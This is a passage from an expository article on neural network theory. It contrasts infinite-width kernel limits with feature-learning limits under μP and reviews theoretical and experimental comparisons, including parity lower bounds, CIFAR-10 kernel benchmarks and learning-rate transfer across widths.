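The first-order formula predicts a rise of exactly 1 in both columns. It fails under the mean-field scaling because a quarter of the active neurons have negative readout weights large enough to push their sums below zero, where ReLU cuts off the rest of their contribution. Under the √n scaling, the sums move by only about 1/100, so almost none cross zero.

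The step also changes the similarities between inputs in the hidden layer. When these are rescaled so that each input has similarity 1 with itself, the similarity between the training input and an input perpendicular to it falls from 0.318 to 0.285. The next gradient step therefore uses a different kernel.

### Features or a fixed kernel

Yang and Hu call a scaling stable if the activations start at order 1 and neither they nor the outputs grow without bound as n increases, for any fixed number of training steps. They call it trivial if training does not change the outputs in the limit, for example because the learning rate is too small. Their main theorem, the Dynamical Dichotomy, is that every stable, nontrivial abc-parametrization either learns features or trains as a fixed-kernel model, but not both. It learns features if r = 0 and has a fixed kernel if r > 0.

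If r is positive, the movement of the activations vanishes as the network widens, and the first-order formula becomes exact, as in the NTK limit. The converse, that a network whose features move cannot follow a fixed kernel, is harder to prove and is false for some networks. One example is a linear network with one hidden layer under the mean-field scaling, with only its input weights trained. Its activations move by order 1, but its output is a linear function of the trained weights, so its kernel is exactly constant.

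A network with a nonlinearity such as tanh can't both learn features and train with a fixed kernel. One gradient step changes each neuron's input sum by an amount proportional to the learning rate. With a fixed kernel, the network's output would also have to change in proportion to the learning rate, however large the rate was, but it can't because tanh levels off. Yang and Hu proved this dichotomy between feature learning and kernel training for tanh and a smooth approximation to ReLU, in fully connected networks trained by stochastic gradient descent.

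The theorem also shows that a stable, nontrivial scaling allows the activations to move if and only if it allows the feature kernel to change. This rules out a scaling under which the activations could only move together, like a rigid rotation, leaving every similarity between inputs unchanged. A new linear readout would gain nothing from such training. Here, "allows" means that the movement does not vanish for some training data at some step. The theorem does not address whether the features are useful for a given task.

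A feature-learning limit of this kind therefore starts from the zero function. With r = 0, the readout's initial weights can be no larger than about 1/n. By the central limit theorem, a sum of n such weights times unrelated activations has size about 1/√n, which goes to zero, so these limits have no Gaussian process at the start. Given the training data, every random start leads to the same function in the limit, so Neal's reading of a random network as a draw from a prior does not apply.

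The dichotomy also rules out repairing NTK theory by adding a correction to the kernel rule, such as a term quadratic in the error. Yang and Hu point out that no abc-parametrization has a corrected rule of this kind as its infinite-width limit.

### Adam and other architectures

Most large networks are trained with Adam or a similar optimizer. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so a weight with tiny gradients moves about as far as one with large gradients. This might seem to make lazy training impossible.

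*Tensor Programs IVb* (Yang and Littwin, 2023) proved that the dichotomy between feature learning and lazy training also holds for optimizers that compute each weight's update from that weight's own past and present gradients. In the lazy case, a fixed nonlinear rule replaces the kernel. It converts the errors on the training examples, including past errors if the optimizer has a memory, into the next change in the outputs. The features still do not move, and pretraining is as useless as in the kernel limit. The proof needs a smooth nonlinearity that resembles ReLU. It also needs the gradients to be of order 1 when they reach the optimizer's formula, because otherwise the formula would act only on extremely small or extremely large numbers.

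The optimizer can still determine whether a network learns features under a particular scaling. In the standard parametrization with learning rate 1/n, Adam's first step changes every entry of a hidden matrix by about 1/n. A neuron in the next layer sums n such changes, all aligned with the activations, so its value changes by order 1. Ordinary gradient descent would change each entry by only about n^(−3/2), and the neuron's value by about n^(−1/2). Yang and Littwin therefore remark that networks in the standard parametrization learn features when trained with Adam and a tuned learning rate, and suggest that this may have contributed to Adam's success.

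The remark seems to conflict with their stability condition. The readout's initial weights are still of order 1/√n, so features that move by order 1 along them should raise the outputs by order √n. The hidden layers do learn, but the outputs violate the theorem's requirement that they stay bounded.

The classification of scalings covers only fully connected networks. For other architectures, Yang and Littwin state a μP limit and an NTK limit. The μP limit applies to any architecture that can be written as a tensor program with smooth enough nonlinearities. The NTK limit also requires that the outputs average to zero at the start and that every trainable weight belong to a vector or matrix that grows with the width, which excludes, for example, a single trainable number that multiplies a whole layer. Yang and Littwin omit the proofs, which they consider easy adaptations of the fully connected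 case. Unlike in that case, a μP limit does not have to start from the zero function. For example, if a network's output is the average of its last layer's ReLU activations, the output is positive from the start.

The division between lazy scalings and those that learn features is sharp in the limit, but it can also look gradual at real widths. For every s between 0 and 1/2, Yang and Littwin describe a stable scaling in which each hidden layer's activations change by order n^(−s), where n is the width. μP has s = 0, the NTK scaling has s = 1/2, and every scaling with s above zero is lazy in the limit. But with s = 0.1, the activations of a network of width 10,000 still change by about 0.4, and reducing that change to 0.01 would require a width of 10²⁰.

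### When the outputs may diverge

The dichotomy implies that networks in the standard parametrization should stop learning features as their width n grows. Engineers tune one learning rate for all layers of these networks at each model size. Under ordinary gradient descent, this rate would have to fall like 1/n to keep the outputs bounded, and the features would then stop changing during training. In practice, these networks keep learning features, and their best learning rates often fall more like 1/√n.

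In *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*, Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025) first tested two possible explanations based on finite width. The first was that the weight changes align with the activations less well than the theory assumes. In transformers trained for about 2,000 batches, the alignment tended to weaken over time but hardly depended on the width n. The second was that a large learning rate makes the loss jump at first and then settle in a flatter region where large steps are safe. For a small linear network in the standard parametrization, they showed that this mechanism would still require a learning rate of order 1/n.

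Their own explanation is based on the loss function. A classifier, or a language model choosing the next token, outputs one score per option, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct option. Its derivative with respect to an option's score is that option's predicted probability, minus 1 if the option is correct, so it always lies between −1 and 1.

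Suppose a step overshoots and raises an output from 0 to 100 when the label is 1. Under squared loss the error is 99, so the next step is about 99 times as large as the first, and training diverges. Under cross-entropy, if the 100 is the score of the correct option and the other scores are near 0, the derivative is almost zero. Even if the 100 belongs to a wrong option, the derivative is only about 1, so the gradients don't reflect how large the scores have become.

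For fully connected networks with at least two hidden layers, trained by gradient descent with learning rate proportional to n^(−c), Haas and colleagues prove that cross-entropy gives three regimes:

- With c at least 1, everything stays bounded and the features freeze.
- With c between 1/2 and 1, the outputs grow like n^(1−c), but the activations and gradients stay bounded. They call this controlled divergence, and it includes c = 1/2.
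- With c below 1/2, the activations and gradients diverge as well.

Under squared loss the middle regime does not exist, and any c below 1 makes training diverge. The table gives the sizes at width 10,000 under cross-entropy, leaving out constants.

| c | Learning rate | Outputs | Movement of hidden layers | Movement of input layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.000001 |
| 3/4 | 0.001 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.00001 |
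| 1/2 | 0.01 | 100 | 1 | 0.0001 |

The earlier layer-by-layer count gives the same exponents, c − 1/2 for hidden matrices and c + 1/2 for the input layer. At c = 1/2, updates to each hidden matrix change its layer's activations by order 1 at any width, so the standard parametrization has a limit that learns features. This does not contradict the dichotomy, because the theorem assumes bounded outputs, but that assumption excludes a case close to common practice.

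Experiments support this account. Haas and colleagues trained fully connected networks on images, at widths up to 16,384, and GPT-style transformers on text, at widths up to 4,096 (1.4 billion parameters). On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the best learning rate fell roughly like 1/n under squared loss and like 1/√n under cross-entropy. The best learning rate for transformers trained with ordinary gradient descent also followed 1/√n. In fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, the hidden layers kept moving by the same amount as the width grew, while the effect of training the input layer faded. The predicted exponents for these networks were already accurate at width 512.

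They also predicted that cross-entropy would beat squared loss by a wide margin only in the standard parametrization, because under μP every layer can learn with either loss. Results from eight-layer networks on both image datasets matched this prediction.

Adam rescales gradients, which lowers the threshold for stable hidden layers to a learning rate of order 1/n. Deep fully connected networks mostly followed this limit. Transformers could use larger rates, close to 1/√n, but only when their layer normalization had trainable scale parameters. Without these, the best rate scaled more like 1/n. The theorem does not cover this case.

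In the limit at c = 1/2, the scores grow without bound, so an infinitely wide network becomes completely certain of a training example after a single step on it. Real networks are far from this limit because √n grows slowly. It increases only eightfold between width 256 and width 16,384, and a small constant in the learning rate can keep the scores moderate. But as width grows, the network's behavior keeps changing and the input layer learns less. Haas and colleagues therefore still recommend μP's learning rates for scaling up.

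### Computing a limit that learns features

The tensor program technique applies to feature learning as well as to kernels, though feature learning takes more computation. Yang and Hu applied the existing Master Theorem to the whole training run, which gives the limit under any stable abc-parametrization.

With one hidden layer and μP, it is enough to follow a typical neuron with input weight U and readout weight V, both treated as random variables. At the start they are independent standard Gaussians. If each input is a single number and η = 1, the output at x is

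f(x) = E[V φ(xU)],

and a step on the example xₜ, where the loss has derivative χ, changes the two weights to

V − χ φ(xₜU) and U − χ xₜ V φ′(xₜU).

The neurons influence one another only through χ, which depends on the average over all neurons. After one step, U depends on V and, if φ is nonlinear, is generally no longer Gaussian. Computing later steps requires the joint distribution of U and V at every step.

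Training can be worked out by hand for a linear network, where φ is the identity and f(x) = x·E[VU]. This example uses a single training point, x = 1 with label 1, and half the squared error as the loss. The initial weights are U₀ and V₀.

| Step | V | U | Output at x = 1 | χ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | V₀ | U₀ | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | V₀ + U₀ | V₀ + U₀ | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

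Because the learning rate is too high, the network overshoots and then stops learning. At steps 0 and 2, it outputs zero for every input and makes the same error on the same example. Yet the next update raises the output to 2 after step 0 and changes nothing after step 2. No rule based only on the outputs could predict both results, whereas in the kernel limit the outputs, the labels and the kernel are enough to predict each update. Yang and Hu describe a similar case in which training has switched off every ReLU neuron.

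In linear networks, U and V remain combinations of U₀ and V₀, so a few coefficients describe infinitely many neurons. With more inputs and outputs, the infinitely wide network is equivalent to a finite linear one whose width is the number of inputs plus the number of outputs. Yang and Hu used this shortcut to compute the limits in their experiments.

Deeper nonlinear networks have no such shortcut. When the network multiplies its current activations by a hidden matrix W, the result in the limit has several parts. One is Gaussian and correlated with the corresponding part at every earlier step. Another comes from the dependence between W and its transpose. There is also one term for each past update, weighted by the similarity between the activations at that update and the current ones. At step 1,000 there are 1,000 of these terms, and each contains expected values over quantities from earlier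 in the run. The NTK limit, by contrast, requires computing only one kernel, before training starts.

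## How much is lost when features stay fixed

A model with fixed features can still fit any labels it is trained on, so any disadvantage must appear in the number of examples it needs or in its accuracy on new inputs. Mathematicians can compute this disadvantage for some target functions, but experiments on real tasks have given mixed results.

### Three secret bits out of a hundred

Suppose every input consists of 100 bits, each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and its label is the product of the bits at the same three unknown positions. Such a function is called a parity. There are 161,700 possible targets, one for each choice of three positions.

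Given m training inputs x₁, …, xₘ, kernel regression produces a predictor of the form

f(x) = a₁k(x, x₁) + … + aₘk(x, xₘ).

When the features are fixed, the labels affect only their coefficients. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) therefore describes infinitely wide networks with a frozen NTK as "rather shallow in terms of model complexity, however deep they may appear".

So whichever target is the true one, the predictor lies in the same m-dimensional space of functions. The closest it can come to the target is the target's projection onto that space, a step that *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2022) also uses for fixed features. The limit on learning follows in three steps:

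1. Any two of the parities are uncorrelated. For example, the parity of bits 1, 2 and 3 times the parity of bits 1, 2 and 4 equals bit 3 times bit 4, which averages to zero.
2. One function cannot resemble many uncorrelated targets at once. If its mean square is 1, its squared correlations with all 161,700 parities add up to at most 1.
3. An m-dimensional space has m perpendicular directions, so the shares of the targets that it captures add up to at most m. On average, it captures at most m/161,700 of a target.

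With 10,000 examples, a model with fixed features can capture at most 6.2% of the target's mean square. At that limit, if the rest of the prediction behaves like Gaussian noise, the prediction has the correct sign about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Capturing half of the target's mean square takes at least 80,850 examples.

The kernel of a fully connected network treats all bits alike, so every triple is equally hard for it and the limit applies to each one. A convolutional kernel can do better when the three positions are neighbors, but it does worse on other triples. The calculation does not depend on width, regularization, or early stopping.

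The difficulty is not a lack of information. Each labeled example rules out about half of the wrong triples, so 30 examples almost always leave only the right one, and a program that checked every triple would find it. For longer parities, the kernel's limit tightens quickly:

| Bits in the parity | Possible targets | Most that 10,000 examples can capture |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 161,700 | 6.2% |
| 4 | 3,921,225 | 0.26% |
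| 5 | 75,287,520 | 0.013% |

### What networks gain by learning features

The known guarantees for networks that learn features require far more than a few dozen examples to find the three bits. For a parity of k uniformly random bits out of d, *Provable Guarantees for Neural Networks via Gradient Feature Learning* (2023) proves that a network can learn the target from O(d^k) examples. With k = 3 and d = 100, that is about a million, leaving out constants, which is no improvement on the kernel. The proven advantage is in size, since the number of neurons depends on k but not on d, whereas a fixed-feature model needs a number of features that grows like a power of d, with an exponent proportional to k.

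Gradient descent has trouble learning a parity of three random input bits because it learns from averages over the data. The simplest of these is the average of the label times one input bit, which is zero for every bit, including the three that determine the label.

Inputs with more structure can reveal which bits are secret. Suppose the three secret bits are set to agree in half of the examples and are random in the rest. When they agree, the label equals each of them, so over all the data the average of label times bit is 0.5 for a secret bit and 0 for any other. With 400 examples, the averages for the other 97 bits scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05, so the secret bits stand out. A gradient step can then put most of the weight on those three, which leaves little of the task to learn. *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks* stresses that this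 kind of input structure is crucial to the network's advantage.

Daniely and Malach proved a separation for parities with inputs of this general kind in 2020. According to *Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels* (2021), they showed that gradient descent on a network with one hidden layer reaches a small hinge loss, a measure of error that equals 1 for a predictor that always outputs zero. The network's size and the number of steps grow only polynomially with the number of bits. Every kernel method whose dimension and norm are at most polynomial has a hinge loss of at least 1/3. (The dimension is the number of features, and the norm measures how large the coefficients on them must be.)

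Daniely and Malach proved this separation for a network trained on the exact average over all possible inputs, so their theorem doesn't give the number of samples needed. Their lower bound also doesn't cover the kernel of an infinitely wide network, because that kernel can have infinitely many features. *Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels* mentions a then-unpublished extension that restricts only the norm.

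Sample sizes are easier to compare directly when the target depends on a single direction, as in f(x) = σ(w·x), where w is an unknown unit vector in d dimensions. *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (2019) compares two ways of learning this target from m examples. Gradient descent on a single neuron needs on the order of d log d examples, after which its error falls like (d log d)/m. A kernel that depends only on the lengths of the inputs and the angle between them learns σ one polynomial degree at a time. If m lies well between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), the kernel learns only the part of σ up to degree ℓ.

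In 100 dimensions, d log d is about 460. How much of the target the kernel misses depends on the shape of σ. The table shows the missing part as a share of the target's mean square, calculated from the theorem's formula for two choices of σ that rise from −1 to 1.

| Shape of σ | Well between 100 and 1,000,000 examples | Well between 1,000,000 and 10,000,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle curve, reaching 0.68 at w·x = 1 | 4.5% | 0.5% |
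| Nearly a sudden step | 36% | 26% |

A straight line already approximates the gentle curve well, so little is lost by keeping the features fixed. For the step, giving the fixed-feature model ten thousand times as much data barely helps. The comparison favors the network, a single neuron that has the correct σ built in and only has to learn w.

Depth can widen the gap. *Backward Feature Correction* (2020) constructs target functions with L layers, each of which doubles the polynomial's degree. Under the paper's conditions, a deep network reaches an error of 1/d^100 with a number of examples polynomial in d. A kernel needs more examples than a thousandth of the number of ways to choose 2^(L−1) items from d, even to reach the much larger error of 1/d^0.01. With d = 100, this lower bound is about 3,900 examples for three layers and 186 million for four.

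These theorems concern finite networks, but infinitely wide networks can have the same advantage. Yang and Hu cite a 2020 result by Chizat and Bach on wide networks with one hidden layer. Such a network can find low-dimensional structure in its inputs under mean-field scaling but not under NTK scaling. Under mean-field scaling, the bound on its test error does not grow with the total number of input dimensions.

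Kernel methods can gain some of this advantage if the kernel can change. *Iteratively reweighted kernel machines efficiently learn sparse functions* (2025) studies a method that fits a kernel predictor, gives more weight to the input coordinates that seem to matter, and fits again. The lower bounds for fixed kernels don't apply to this method, because the labels influence its similarity scores.

### Word analogies and handwritten characters

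Yang and Hu chose two practical tasks that depend heavily on learned representations. The first was Word2Vec, an early method that learns a vector for each word from the words around it. They used a linear network with one hidden layer that took the average of the surrounding words and scored candidates for the missing word. A word's hidden activations served as its vector.

The training text came from Wikipedia. The smaller dataset, text8, has 100 million characters and 71,291 distinct words, and the larger, fil9, has 142,276 distinct words. The test used analogies. To answer "what is to queen as man is to woman?", the program computes man − woman + queen from the word vectors and picks the word whose vector best matches the result.

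| Training text | Width 256 | Width 1,024 | Infinite width, μP | Infinite width, fixed kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text8 | 41.58% | 42.56% | 43.31% | 0.0% |
| fil9 | 54.24% | 55.69% | 56.45% | 0.0% |

The zeros are theoretical predictions. The test depends directly on the hidden representation, and in the kernel limit the word vectors stay random, so the program picks a word at random and is right about once in 71,000 tries on text8. The zeros therefore illustrate the theorem, but they do not measure how well a fixed kernel would predict missing words, the task the network was trained on.

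The second test scored the model's outputs on Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. The model sees one drawing of each of five characters and must then classify new drawings of the same five, so guessing gives 20% accuracy. Yang and Hu trained every model with a simplified version of MAML, which looks for starting weights that a few gradient steps on a handful of examples can turn into a good classifier. The readout carries over from training to testing, so the theorem that pretraining is useless in the kernel limit does not determine the result.

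The kernel limit of a linear network scored 41.7%, while a linear network with only eight hidden neurons scored 64.5% under μP. Wider μP networks scored higher, approaching the μP limit. That limit also beat the kernels of ReLU networks, so in this test learning features helped more than having a nonlinearity.

Both linear models compute weighted sums of the pixels, so they can represent exactly the same functions. The gap between them therefore comes from how they generalize from the five drawings.

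Suppose each drawing of a character has two pixels, where the first identifies the character and the second is noise. The examples are (1, 2) for character A and (−1, −2) for character B, and a new drawing of A is (1, −2). Its dot product is 1 − 4 = −3 with the example of A and 3 with that of B, so a fixed linear kernel misclassifies it as B. If earlier training has stretched the first coordinate of the representation by a factor of 3, the dot products become 9 − 4 = 5 and −5, which gives the correct answer, A.

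The μP limit for deep nonlinear networks required too much computation for these tests. In *Efficient Computation of Deep, Nonlinear, Infinite-Width Neural Networks that Learn Features*, Yang, Santacroce and Hu (2022) introduced a less demanding limit, in which each gradient step is projected onto a low-dimensional space. They found that it outperformed finite networks trained in the usual way on CIFAR-10 and Omniglot, closing the gap left by the NTK. It still requires a lot of computation, because memory grows in proportion to the number of training steps and computing time grows with the square of that number.

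### Image classification

In a large comparison on CIFAR-10, *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2020) found that whether finite networks outperform their infinite-width limits depends on the architecture. Microsoft's *On infinitely wide neural networks that exhibit feature learning* states that the NNGP and NTK limits underperform finite networks on image classification, Word2Vec and Omniglot, which is too simple for images.

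The fully connected networks had three layers of width 2,048, and the convolutional networks had eight layers with 512 channels each. The basic training recipe used stochastic gradient descent with a small constant learning rate, squared loss and no regularization. The kernel predictions came from solving the regression equations exactly. The ranges in the table cover the standard and NTK parametrizations.

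| Architecture | One trained network | Average of 64 trained networks | NNGP kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 46.2–47.8% | 58.1% | 58.6% |
| Convolution, no pooling | 56.7–60.7% | 67.3–71.3% | 66.7% |
| Convolution, pooling over all positions | 80.3–80.6% | 84.1–85.2% | 78.0% |

It is fairer to compare the fixed kernel with an average of 64 networks than with a single network. Kernel regression gives the average prediction over all random initializations, while a single network's prediction includes noise from its own initialization. Averaging 64 networks removes most of that noise. Compared with this average, the kernel does almost as well for fully connected networks, up to five points worse for convolutional networks without pooling, and six or seven points worse with pooling. Compared with a single network, the kernel does better in two of the three rows.

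Lee and colleagues also trained linearized networks, which replace each network with its first-order approximation at the starting weights. This keeps the kernel fixed without changing the network's width. For fully connected networks, linearizing lowered accuracy by about five points in the standard parametrization and raised it by about two in the NTK parametrization. For convolutional networks without pooling, it lowered accuracy by four or five points. With pooling, the linearized network trained so slowly that it had not fitted the training data after ten million steps, so its score of about 70% is weak evidence about the effect of fixing the features.

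The trained networks gained more from changes to the training procedure. In the NTK parametrization, a convolutional network without pooling reached 61.3% with weight decay, which pulls the weights toward zero. It reached 75.9%, nine points above the kernel, when training also stopped early. Lee and colleagues note that weight decay and large learning rates can break the correspondence with kernels even in wide networks.

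Tests on shifted images showed a more specific sign of adaptation. In the infinite-width limit without pooling, sharing weights between positions has no effect on the outputs, so as the shift grew, a wide convolutional network lost accuracy as quickly as a fully connected one. A narrower network with 128 channels and weight decay was much more robust because it had learned from the data to use the shared weights.

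Data augmentation, which adds shifted and mirrored copies of the training images, increased the trained networks' lead:

| Architecture | Tuned network with augmentation | Best kernel with augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 67.4–69.4% | 62.4% |
| Convolution, no pooling | 83.0–85.6% | 73.2% |
| Convolution, pooling over all positions | 86.5–86.7% | 84.8% |

Part of this lead may come from limits on computing power. Computing the pooling kernel for all of CIFAR-10 took about 1,200 hours of GPU time, and the computation needed for kernel regression rises steeply as images are added. Lee and colleagues therefore split the augmented images into batches, fitted a kernel predictor to each, and averaged the results, whereas a network can train on all of the images.

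Preprocessing helped the kernels more than the networks. A method that reduces correlations between pixels raised the pooling kernel's accuracy from 78.0% to 83.5%, within one or two points of a single trained network. A fixed transformation of the inputs thus provided some of what the network had gained from training.

These scores are outdated, and even in 2020 the best image classifiers did far better on CIFAR-10. The differences within the tables are more useful than the scores themselves. The forum post *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can’t Learn Features* claims that kernels match trained networks on simple tasks and fall behind as tasks become more complex. In the comparison by Lee and colleagues, the gap varies with the architecture even though the task stays the same, so task complexity cannot be the whole explanation.

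### Infinitely many frozen features

The standard explanation for the kernels' weaker results is that they cannot adapt to the data. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), for example, describes feature learning as entirely absent in the NTK limit. In *Infinite Width Models That Work*, Sernau (2024) accepts that the features are frozen but argues that this does not matter, because an infinitely wide layer already contains every feature that training could have produced and the readout only has to select the useful ones.

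The argument treats the last hidden layer as a population of neurons. Let ω stand for all the weights that determine one neuron's activation g_ω(x), and let ρ(ω) be the density of neurons with weights ω. The output is an average over the population,

f(x) = ∫ ρ(ω) g_ω(x) M_ω dω,

where M_ω is the readout weight of a neuron of type ω. Feature learning moves neurons around and so changes ρ to a new density ρ′. But the output depends only on the product of density and readout weight. A frozen model can therefore keep ρ and multiply each M_ω by ρ′(ω)/ρ(ω), which gives the same output for every input.

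For example, let each neuron have one weight u, drawn from a standard Gaussian, and suppose that training would raise every neuron's weight by 1. The frozen model can imitate this by multiplying each neuron's readout weight by exp(u − 1/2). This makes a neuron at u = 2 count 4.5 times as much, and one at u = −1 count 0.22 times as much.

Under Sernau's theorem, a suitable change to the readout can replace any change in the features, as long as the density is differentiable and covers all possible weights. Sernau adds that ordinary gradient descent on the readout is enough. If a change to the features would lower the loss, the equivalent change to the readout would too, so the readout's gradient cannot be zero. Gradient descent on the readout would therefore stop only where learning features could not lower the loss either.

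To explain the kernels' weaker performance, Sernau blames the optimizer. The usual kernel limits describe plain gradient descent, whereas most successful networks use Adam or something similar. Adam can't be copied exactly at infinite width, because it stores an estimate of the gradient's size for every weight. Sernau replaces these estimates with their average over all neurons and obtains a new kernel rule. With one example per step and a readout that starts at zero, the output after t steps is

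f(x) = −α [c₁χ₁k(x, x₁) + … + cₜχₜk(x, xₜ)],

where α is the learning rate, χᵢ is the derivative of the loss on example i, and cᵢ is a factor that reflects momentum and the adaptive step size. Plain gradient descent is the case where every cᵢ is 1.

Sernau tested the rule in a six-layer transformer trained on C4, a collection of web text, for 40,000 steps. Besides attention, each layer of a transformer contains a small fully connected network called an MLP. The experiment compared four versions of these MLPs:

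- an ordinary MLP
- an MLP of the same size whose first matrix stays frozen
- a kernel model of the same width with the standard update
- a kernel model of the same width with the Adam-style update

The standard kernel model did worse than the frozen MLP, although neither learns features within the block. The Adam-style kernel performed much like the frozen MLP across a wide range of widths.

### What the objection leaves out

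The theorem concerns which functions a frozen model can represent, and it doesn't bound the number of examples or the training time needed to find them. In the parity example, a kernel with infinitely many features can represent all 161,700 targets, but with 10,000 examples it captures at most 6.2% of the right one. On Omniglot, the two linear models could represent the same functions but scored 41.7% and 64.5%.

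Sernau's formulas show where the argument fails for finite data. After training by gradient descent, the readout weight of neuron ω is a combination of g_ω(x₁), …, g_ω(xₘ), with one term for each training example. The readout that imitates learned features includes the factor ρ′(ω)/ρ(ω) and generally does not have this form, so gradient descent on the frozen model can't reach it. The zero-gradient argument concerns only the training loss, and two models that fit the training examples equally well can still disagree on every new input.

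Imitating learned features can also require enormous readout weights. In the Gaussian example, if training would move the neurons by a distance s instead of 1, the mean square of the correction factor is exp(s²):

| Distance the neurons would move | Mean square of the correction factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 55 |
| 3 | 8,100 |
| 5 | 72,000,000,000 |

A finite frozen network would need roughly that many neurons for enough of them to lie in the right region by chance. An infinite network has enough neurons there, but its readout weights are still large. Unless a readout with smaller weights gives the same function, the function's norm is large, and standard guarantees for kernel regression then require more examples.

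The parity limit also applies to the Adam-style rule. The rule changes the coefficients in front of k(x, x₁), …, k(x, xₜ), but the predictor is still a weighted sum of these functions, one for each example. The three-step argument holds for any coefficients cᵢ, so no choice of them can raise the 6.2%.

Sernau's kernel also differs from the usual NTK. Because the features don't move in the NTK limit, Sernau freezes the hidden layers and trains only the last layer. The new rule therefore uses the feature kernel and leaves out the hidden layers' share of the fit, which was half of the first step in the earlier ReLU example. This may not hurt accuracy, since Lee and colleagues usually found the NNGP kernel better than the NTK, but the experiment does not test an Adam version of the full NTK.

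The transformer experiment is also a limited test of feature learning because it replaced only the MLPs. The attention layers and word vectors could still learn features and pass them on to the frozen parts. The result that would support the main claim is still missing, because the Adam-style kernel matched the MLP with a frozen first matrix, not the ordinary MLP. Sernau expects both frozen versions to converge to the ordinary model as the width grows, but left that experiment to future work.

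The objection does expose a flaw in some comparisons. The gap between a kernel trained by plain gradient descent and a network trained with Adam reflects the difference in optimizers as well as the difference in features. In Sernau's transformer, the optimizer alone made a clear difference.

Differences in optimization cannot explain the results on CIFAR-10. Lee and colleagues solved the kernel equations exactly, so no better optimizer could have fitted the kernels more closely, and they trained the networks with plain stochastic gradient descent. The average of 64 pooling networks still beat the kernel by at least six points.

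## What stays the same when features are learned

In the kernel limits, the architecture and the scale of the initial weights fix every similarity score between inputs, and training doesn't change them. When networks learn features, the scores also depend on the data, the learning rate and the length of training, so any two networks are less obviously going to agree on them. Networks of one design might still learn the same features at every large width. The limit theorems for μP, the scaling that keeps features changing during training at any width, address this possibility. Networks of different designs might also learn similar features from similar data, but the theorems don't cover that case.

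### One design at many widths

The μP theorems guarantee that very wide networks agree, but they don't specify how wide the networks must be. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, measured this by training the same architectures under μP at many widths. Most runs rarely or never repeated a training example, so memorization could not distort the comparison. The table gives the width from which the loss curves nearly coincided.

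| Task | Network | Width needed |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m (5 million small images), one pass | Residual network | 128 channels |
| ImageNet (a million photographs), four passes with randomly altered copies | Residual network | about 512 channels |
| Wikitext-103 (Wikipedia articles), one pass | Four-layer transformer | about 4,000 |

All of these widths are within the range that people use. GPT-3, for comparison, has width 12,288.

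Equal losses would be weak evidence by themselves, because two networks can make equally many mistakes on different examples. Vyas and colleagues therefore tracked the score each network gave to the correct answer on individual held-out images and words. These scores got steadily closer to the widest network's as width grew. In the residual networks trained on CIFAR-5m, the hidden neurons' input sums followed a Gaussian distribution before training and a clearly different one afterwards, and the trained distribution was almost the same at every large width. Feature kernels and the transformers' attention weights also converged as width grew.

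The agreement between widths depends on the scaling. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, Vyas and colleagues set up convolutional networks so that the NTK scaling and μP gave identical training at width 128, and then widened them. The wider networks trained slightly faster under μP and soon behaved alike, but under the NTK scaling they trained more slowly and their kernels matched the labels less well. The powers of n predict this, since widening a network under the NTK scaling makes its features move less.

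On ImageNet and in language modeling, the narrower networks kept up with the wide ones for a while and then fell behind. Wider networks kept up for longer. Part of the gap comes from random variation in the starting weights, which averaging many networks removes. But a single wide network still beat an average of many narrow ones, so most of the gap is systematic. Vyas and colleagues traced a similar gap in a small example to the kernel's eigenvectors. The narrow networks' kernels had nearly the same eigenvalues as the wide networks' kernels, but more of the target lay along eigenvectors that are slow to learn.

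Late in training, the losses closely fitted the formula C·n^(−β) + D, which suggests that they approach a limit as the width n grows. The exponent β differed between tasks and was far from 1, the value that follows from treating finite width as a small correction to the infinite network. So a theory of the limit doesn't yet explain how real networks approach it.

Training repeatedly on the same data weakened the agreement further. When Vyas and colleagues made many passes over 200,000 images, the test losses still converged across the widths they had the compute to train, but the training losses did not. When half the labels in a smaller data set were random, some averages of narrow networks even beat averages of wide ones.

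### Tuning a small network to train a large one

If networks of different widths train alike, engineers can search for a good learning rate on a narrow network and reuse it on a wide one, after applying the powers of n that μP prescribes. This is called learning-rate transfer. The compute needed for a training run grows roughly as the square of the width, so each trial at width 128 takes about 1/256 as much compute as one at width 2,048.

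The basic argument for transfer is that if the curve of final loss against learning rate approaches a fixed curve with a single lowest point as the network widens, the best learning rate approaches the rate at that point. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) makes this rigorous for deep linear networks, where the best rate under μP converges to a constant above zero. Under the standard and NTK parametrizations, the best rate shifts substantially with width. There is still no proof for general networks, according to *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026).

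Even a proof of convergence would not make transfer useful, because the best rate might settle only at enormous widths. Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, compare two speeds:

- how fast the best achievable loss approaches its infinite-width value, and
- how fast the best learning rate does.

Near its lowest point, the loss curve is approximately a parabola, so an error of size b in the learning rate raises the loss roughly in proportion to b². Suppose that, as the width n grows, the loss gap shrinks like 1/√n and the error in the learning rate shrinks like 1/n. Between width 100 and width 10,000, the loss gap then shrinks by a factor of 10, while the extra loss from a transferred learning rate shrinks by a factor of 10,000. A small network would therefore be excellent for tuning the large network's learning rate even if its own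 loss were much worse. Ghosh and colleagues prove that, for a given computing budget, transfer beats tuning at full size exactly when the extra loss from transfer shrinks faster than the loss gap.

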